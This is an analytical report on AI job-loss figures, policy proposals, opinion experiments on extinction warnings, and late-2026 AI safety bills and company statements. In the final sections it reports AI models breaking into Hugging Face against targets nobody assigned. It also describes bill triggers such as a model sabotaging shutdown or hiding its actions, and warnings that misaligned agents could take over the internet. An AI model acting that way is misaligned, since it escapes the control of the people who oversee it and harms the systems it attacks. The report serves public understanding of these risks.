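The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

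Monthly counts of announced AI layoffs vary widely. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI did not become less capable between May and October, so the count depends heavily on which employers announced cuts and how they chose to explain them.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers reporting mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none said yes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). Companies may overstate AI's role to please investors and understate it to avoid questions from officials, so its actual role probably lies somewhere between what they tell investors and what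 they tell the state. The first year of New York filings also ended just as employers elsewhere began to cite AI much more often.

Some researchers estimate job losses without asking employers. Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was reducing American employment growth by about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers, and adding about 9,000 by making others more useful, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The pace could increase, but to replace 97 million people in ten years, AI would have to displace about 800,000 a month, more than thirty times Goldman's figure.

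Goldman also studied more than 15,000 people who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. The government survey it used doesn't record whether AI was the cause, so the bank scored each person on how much of their occupation's work AI could do, how widely their industry used AI, and whether their employer had abolished the position. It treated the top 30 per cent as probably displaced by AI. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that people in this group who lost jobs from 2025 onwards took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Before 2023 there was no significant difference, which suggests that the score picks up something new.

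AI may not be the only cause of worsening job prospects. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that prospects in the occupations most open to automation were already getting worse before ChatGPT came out, and suggests higher interest rates as one possible reason.

Counting layoffs also misses people whom companies never hire. NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI?* reports that Stanford researchers found employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19 per cent below what they would expect from less exposed jobs. They attributed the gap mainly to reduced hiring. In CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts layoff announcements, says technology companies are moving spending from staff to AI, which takes money away from jobs whether or not AI replaces them.

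AI has probably caused a small share of recent American layoffs and done more harm to young people looking for their first job. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, so job losses on the scale of the Senate forecast have not begun.

### The productivity argument

Scherer doubts mass job loss for a more basic reason. Automation destroys jobs by letting each worker produce more, and he sees no sign that AI is raising output per worker. He cites a 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19 per cent, though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up.

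Most companies' experience still supports Scherer. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), published in August, reports a figure as bleak as any in his essay. Software is an exception. The experiment Scherer cites, which METR ran, tested tools from early 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 METR's researchers were crediting AI with much of the acceleration in Anthropic's own work. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses use AI, but more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing do, so large gains in a few industries could coexist with small gains nationally.

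Scherer's conclusion wouldn't follow even if no company had gained from AI yet. Employers can dismiss people because they expect AI to do the work later, and those people lose their jobs even if it never does.

### What governments could do about it

People who accept the same forecast of unemployment propose very different policies, and the one that sounds most generous can be the most neoliberal. Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) proposed replacing existing welfare programmes with payments to people on low incomes. Charles Murray's *In Our Hands* (2006) proposed a yearly grant in place of programmes that included Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Under such plans, people buy from private firms what the state used to provide. Cash paid on top of public services does not have this effect. Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" proposed taxing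 large companies and land and sharing the proceeds among all adults. This plan is hardly neoliberal, since it taxes capital heavily, but it leaves the companies' owners in charge of AI.

Retraining is neoliberal when it leaves workers to adapt to whatever employers decide, one of the biases Morozov describes. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, Governor Hochul of New York proposed shifting some of the burden to employers by requiring those who make mass layoffs because of AI to give the workers access to training. Sanders's staff doubt that retraining can work at all if AI also takes the jobs people train for.

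Sanders wants to restrict employers. His staff's report calls for a 32-hour week without loss of pay, union recognition once a majority of workers sign cards, better unemployment insurance and a tax on robots. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20 per cent of their shares and 45 per cent of the seats on their boards. None of these proposals is neoliberal, and few are new. Sanders proposed the same shares and board seats when he sought the 2020 presidential nomination. Here a catastrophic scenario helped the left justify policies it already supported.

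Worker ownership is also a poor fit for the forecast of mass job loss, because people who lose their jobs are no longer worker-owners. The report partly addresses this by proposing severance pay in shares. Public ownership avoids the problem. Yanis Varoufakis has argued for a public fund that would hold part of companies' stock and pay everyone a dividend, employed or not.

Legislators have so far passed much less than any of this, mainly disclosure requirements. California's SB 951, which Newsom signed in September 2026, applies from January to mass layoffs that AI or automation caused "in whole or in substantial part". Employers will have to report how many jobs are affected and which functions they are automating, according to The National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). If a company tells investors it is replacing staff with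 AI but tells the state it replaced nobody, anyone will be able to compare the two statements.

New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill that would require yearly reports, including on positions left unfilled because of AI. In August, labour leaders were still urging Hochul to sign it. The sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, had first wanted to tax companies that displaced workers. She told The National Law Review that she dropped the idea because she had no clear answer about where the money would go (*New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026).

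### Planning for more than one future

A government can prepare for job losses without deciding whether the 97 million figure is right. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016. It describes two scenarios for 2030 in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*. In the "Slow" scenario, AI improves at a decelerating pace. Insecure contracts and underemployment spread, but the unemployment rate barely changes, so there is no response. In the "Fast" scenario, AI and robots destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to asset owners before tax systems can adjust.

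The organisation invited unions, companies and civil society groups to a two-day workshop in Washington in July 2026. Participants were to imagine themselves in each future and work backwards to identify "no-regrets" actions, those worth taking in both. Some of the five kinds of policy above meet that standard better than others.

| Policy | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Steady an irregular income, but leave people worse off if services disappear | Essential, if governments can still tax the gains |
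| Retraining | Useful, because there are jobs to move into | Little use once jobs vanish faster than they appear |
| Shorter hours | No help to people who already have too few | Spread the remaining work |
| Public ownership | Pays small dividends | Pays large ones |
| Bargaining rights | Strong, because employers still need staff | Weak once they don't |

Bargaining rights help workers most while they can still strike effectively. Unions have already used these rights without a national forecast of job loss. The Senate report lists dockworkers who won protection against automation, and video game testers at a Microsoft subsidiary whose 2023 agreement commits the company to using AI in ways that don't harm them.

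Unions can attend a workshop without influencing the result. Partnership on AI held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which stops participants from revealing who said what, so outsiders can't tell whose objections changed the recommendations. The organisation plans to publish the recommendations by the end of the year.

In California, TechEquity and its coalition have chosen to pressure legislators directly. Bracy says their agenda is based on the assumption that AI will profoundly affect the economy. TechEquity's review finds the research on job losses unsettled but concludes that nobody has to wait for a consensus before acting.

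## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to public opinion

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms implies that ordinary people who hear the warnings will worry less about everything else. Two political scientists tested this prediction in 2024. Campaigners have since become more interested in what makes worried people act, and their research is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a movement on fear of extinction.

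### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

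In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, and a control group read nothing. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. In the June experiment, the only one to use all three measures, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

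The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjusted values correct for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some would fall below 0.05 by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
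|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
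| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the warnings distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only the February rise has strong statistical support. The warnings may have made some people more worried about AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This fall is what we would expect if Kayser-Bril is right that warnings about the end of civilisation made present harms look small, since biased software may well seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction. But more people answered the same question in the June experiment, and the result was a small rise.

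The June study was large enough to make a large missed effect unlikely. A rise of 0.11 with an unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true change probably lies between −0.18 and +0.40. The same calculation for the other two ten-point ratings of immediate risks gives lower limits of about −0.11 and −0.19. The warnings could therefore have reduced concern by about a fifth of a point out of ten, but probably not by much more. The study had no British participants, however, so the effect in Britain could be larger.

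This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make people indifferent to present harms. Hoes stated the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

### What moves people to act

Even if extinction warnings don't reduce people's concern about other harms, they may do little to make people act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults to see which of 11 arguments about AI's harms made people willing to do something. Extinction came last, the lab reported in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Arguments about AI's effects on the environment worked best, while job losses, the harm people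 mention most often without prompting, came much lower.

On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Because the best argument scored exactly 100, the index probably measures each argument against the strongest one, so we can't tell from the score of 14 how many people the extinction argument moved. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

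The ranking is probably more reliable at its ends than in the middle. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, about 300 people read each argument. With a quarter of them signing a petition, a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

The lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This finding is less secure because the lab could randomly assign arguments but not emotions, and people who get angry about AI may already have been more willing to act. Reading about AI in warfare made participants more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because a war is easier to picture.

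The lab's interests conflict. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and many of them must have been disappointed that extinction came last. But in ZNetwork it later urged climate funders to support campaigns against data centres and follow the example of the Climate Emergency Fund, which the proposal lists among the lab's recent donors. The lab registered the design in advance, which limits how much these interests could have affected the results.

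Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in the United States a few months earlier, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Brussels think tank CFG. They believe AI could cause human extinction and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, but they advise campaigners to stop leading with extinction.

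Trippenbach and colleagues base their advice partly on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent of respondents worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among society's problems. The team concludes that most people care about AI as part of troubles they already have.

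They then tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose among the messages, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall but fourth out of six among 18-to-24-year-olds.

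The results support only some of the paper's advice. It recommends mental health as a theme, but that theme scored poorly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Relationships were not one of the six themes. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw politics as the remedy and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

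Some message will rank first even if none of them changes anyone's mind. But extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries. Their results on jobs differ, possibly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about the environment, or because a short slogan about losing your job appeals to Americans more than a longer argument appeals to the British.

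Neither result applies to catastrophic scenarios in general. An AI-assisted weapon that kills thousands would also be a catastrophe, and the Americans found a message about that more compelling than one about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

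### Present harms as the respectable reason

Trippenbach and colleagues still want to prevent catastrophe. They want campaigns about jobs and children to lead to rules on testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, and they expect those rules to help against catastrophic risks later. California's SB 1047 would have required much the same.

This reverses the critics' charge, because unemployment or child safety would be the political cover and preventing extinction the underlying aim. Trippenbach and colleagues say so openly. Someone who worries only about children would still benefit from better-tested chatbots.

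The plan works less well for jobs. Testing a model before release might stop it from encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, but it wouldn't stop an employer from replacing a clerk with it. Severance pay or a union would help the clerk, but neither would do anything to prevent a machine takeover. Job loss, the theme that moved Americans most, therefore leads least naturally to the rules the paper proposes. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

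### Company heads persuade less than an incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that warnings from company heads carry little weight with one large part of the American public, though critics often assume they carry a great deal. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how much they agree from moment to moment. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

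In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August script, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives too.

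The comparison is less controlled than an experiment because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that the subject sounds like Hollywood. In its summary, Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the work. Still, the result fits the other research, in which concrete stories do better than abstract ones.

The story that worked, about an escaping model, also shifts blame from a company to its machine, in Luccioni and LaCroix's view. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises campaigners to stress the people who design and use AI, so that the public sees it as something people can influence. In the dial tests, at least, participants did not excuse the escaping model's makers, and still wanted AI companies to report incidents and to be able to shut their systems down in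 a crisis.

In the first round, even people who were unworried about the future supported all six policies in the script, so the extinction warning did not add much to their support. One of the six was stronger export controls on AI chips. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get the chips and use them against the United States. This gives some support to the neoconservative charge, because a package presented as AI safety included a hawkish policy. But some conservative men also feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which is hardly a neoconservative position.

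Extinction warnings mobilise some people. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, about 100 volunteers a week joined PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against the AI race, after the Hugging Face incident, twice as many as before. In the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, 681 joined. The two events came close together, so it is hard to say which mattered more, and the numbers are still small. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a couple of hundred people at most attended a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026. By comparison, Seattle's city council received more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres.

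### Which rules frightened people prefer

Fear could serve a neoliberal agenda even without distracting anyone, if frightened people preferred to leave AI to the companies that understand it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence on this. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

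The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the chance that people choose a proposal.

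Safety mattered most. A proposal that put safety first won about 56 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for one that put innovation first. People also preferred government control to company control and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. The preference for safety held in every country except China, where the result leaned the same way but could have been due to chance.

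Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. People who saw a high risk were also more likely to want regulation at all, while left-right ideology made no difference to either preference. These results are the opposite of what the neoliberal charge would imply if it were about public opinion. They don't support the neoconservative charge either, since Americans had no clear preference for national over international rules, though Chinese respondents did prefer national ones.

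The study didn't expose anyone to a warning, so it can't show that fear causes the preference. Cautious people might see more risk in AI and also favour strict rules. Its questions were about risk in general, so respondents could have been thinking of job loss as easily as human extinction, and the blocks of questions covered AI at work, in policing and in war. On workplace AI, people had no clear preference between government and company control, which weakens the case that worry about jobs will lead people to demand public regulation.

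The elite respondents, those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, cared less than everyone else about putting safety first and more about government control. If the officials who write the rules resemble these respondents, they may be less cautious than the public they say they are reassuring.

Polls show the same broad caution. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. A 2026 survey using a panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 77 per cent of Americans thought AI was already behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, or was likely to. It also found that 71 per cent thought people were already using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or were likely to.

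People evidently believe much of the warnings, but they won't necessarily vote or protest because of them. Present harms affect their everyday choices more. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, based on a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, found that 42 per cent deliberately limited their AI use, largely because of privacy and security.

### From individuals to institutions

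None of these studies observed legislators, budgets or lobbyists. Reading a few headlines is weak exposure compared with hearing years of speeches, and Hoes and Gilardi did not check whether the effects lasted. Their control group had also lived through 2023, when the extinction statement was front-page news. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who may already have heard the message.

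A more basic problem is that no experiment has tested whether warnings distract officials. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that lobbyists and officials largely decide an issue when the public cares little about it, and AI ranked low among public concerns in their survey. If warnings distract anyone who matters in such conditions, it will be the officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

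In late 2023, when complaints that extinction warnings distract from present harms were at their height, a researcher in AI governance made an early attempt to look at institutions. The researcher, whose own work was closer to existential risk than to present harms, used five kinds of evidence: policy, internet searches, social media followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's executive order covered present harms, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. But at the British summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions of risk were about existential risk, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with the other issues.

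For internet searches, the researcher built a simple statistical model in which general interest in AI could affect searches about both existential risk and present harms. In the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing besides general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, an assumption the researcher admitted was false.

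The grants are more concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years. DAIR, whose staff are among the sharpest critics of extinction warnings, received $1 million over three years from Ford in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

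Critics of the warnings didn't lose their funding in the first few months, but the sums don't show what they would have received without the warnings. Foundations also often take longer than a few months to change what they fund. Loud warnings may even have helped the critics by making donors feel they should spend something on AI.

Funders have continued to support work on present harms since then. The Climate Emergency Fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, and the same ZNetwork article counts more than 500 organisations from 47 states in one American coalition against data centres. Warnings of extinction grew louder over the same period, so activism on present harms can clearly grow alongside them. But the spread of AI probably drives both, and grants to campaigners don't show how a ministry divides its staff. Finding that out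 would require counting the officials, hearings and enforcement budgets devoted to present harms and to extinction risk, over several years and in countries where the warnings were louder or quieter.

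## Company warnings and bills in Congress in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to shut down dangerous AI models or ban the most powerful ones. The heads of three large AI companies called for slower development, and one of those companies, Anthropic, sold shares to the public for the first time. With so much money at stake, critics had good reason to look for ulterior motives.

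### From July to November

On 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would order the company to act rather than hold a switch itself, starting with milder steps, such as limiting users or computing power, if those were enough. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that outsiders can use. At least one of the two models in the Hugging Face case was unreleased, according to Eastern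 Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Read literally, the bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

That month 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

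In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

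Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on 12 September that made much the same diagnosis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

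1. Outside evaluators get permanent, employee-like access to each leading company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step of the plan. Altman promised to do the same, and Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down, and that every part of the plan that would slow Anthropic depended on others.

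Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September as the date of introduction. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be forcibly dissolved (the "corporate death penalty"), and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.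 A court might decide that some models already on sale meet that definition.

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* set out the main terms. Independent evaluators would assess the laboratories, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

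Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and on 30 November Amodei (2026) outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wanted compulsory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a power to block models whose abilities exceeded their safeguards. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would start as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build the next one. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which is hard to reconcile with the October draft. Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would try a 14-day version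 of the wait.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | A model sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions or pursues a goal its developer never intended; or its unintended conduct causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security orders the company to restrict it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A system matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | A new federal department supervises its destruction |
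| Anthropic's draft, October | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's principles, November | A model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety | Regulators block its training or release |

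### Four suspicious readings

In a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of extinction advertise the product. He says companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to convince investors that they sell the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work such as answering email. He does not accuse Coxon or Amodei of lying, and writes that the risks can be real and the warning can still be part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

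If the warnings are a good pitch, they should help the companies raise money, but the evidence from share prices is mixed. AI stocks fell during the September warnings. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. That blog is scathing about Amodei, so bias in his favour is unlikely to explain the point. Anthropic had also disclosed the training delay in its share filing of 26 October and warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Serazio allows that the pitch may be unintentional, so almost nothing the companies did could prove him wrong, which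 makes his argument less informative than it first appears.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, written for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) finds the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, because they came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She doesn't try to guess what the executives believe. She also thinks that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out its use in war.

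Opposition to present harms didn't noticeably weaken after the warnings, as it should have if they had distracted the public. Candidates of both parties were still campaigning on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in November. The bills in Congress are better evidence for Lennard. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, all the American bills on advanced AI cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by poorly supervised models, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. But federal bills on present harms were stuck before September too. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed letting parents sue when AI products harm their children, and no federal AI law has passed since. As for war, the company whose chief executive warned loudest had already fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on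 military use.

The British magazine Prospect describes the warnings as a story the industry has taught the public to believe. It says journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best, so they greeted Hubinger's 10 per cent figure with awe and asked little about where it came from. The linguist Emily Bender tells the magazine that countering the companies' power needs "many different kinds of expertise". Jack Stilgoe of University College London fears that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology that already exists.

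This view implies that legislators take their idea of the danger from the companies, and to a large extent they do. Anthropic wrote one of the competing bills, and company employees endorsed another. But the Kill Switch Act responds to actual attacks by models on targets nobody had given them, and Stilgoe's word "fantasy" does not fit those. Prospect also plays down general-purpose AI, arguing that the real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, yet general-purpose models carried out the break-ins. Its complaint about who counts as an expert is more convincing, because someone who understands how a model pursues a goal may know very little about hospitals or policing.

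Zeteo, a left-wing American news site, uses the warnings to argue for nationalising the companies. It interprets the thresholds in Anthropic's draft as allowing a model to kill or injure 50 people, and calls it nihilistic for Hubinger to keep building something that might kill everyone. It says outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

Zeteo's criticism of the numbers is unfair to Anthropic. CSIS found that American bills generally define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic (2026) had recommended following the definition in California's SB 53. Limiting when a judge may suspend a model also doesn't make smaller harms lawful, and companies would remain liable for them under the proposal in Amodei's November essay. Zeteo had a stronger argument available about the word "imminent".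 California's law refers to a "material" risk and uses the definition mainly to decide what companies must assess and report. The draft uses a stricter test to decide what the government may stop. A model that would help somebody make a biological weapon next year poses a material risk, but a judge might not find that risk imminent.

The draft would also protect Anthropic from another shutdown like the one in June, because officials would have to persuade a court first. This safeguard is reasonable for any company, and Anthropic has a direct interest in it.

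### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is plainly false that the companies' warnings are hype, a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture. He gives three reasons.

Experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Yoshua Bengio, who had never worked for a leading company, began campaigning in 2023. Others, including Coxon, gave up money to speak out. Alexander exaggerates slightly when he lists Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, since Hinton worked for Google until he resigned to talk about the dangers.

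This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that people outside the companies share it. It doesn't answer Bender's objection, because all these experts come from the field that she thinks already has too much influence. Yann LeCun, the third "godfather" of deep learning, runs an AI company and isn't worried, so a financial interest in AI doesn't reliably make people issue warnings.

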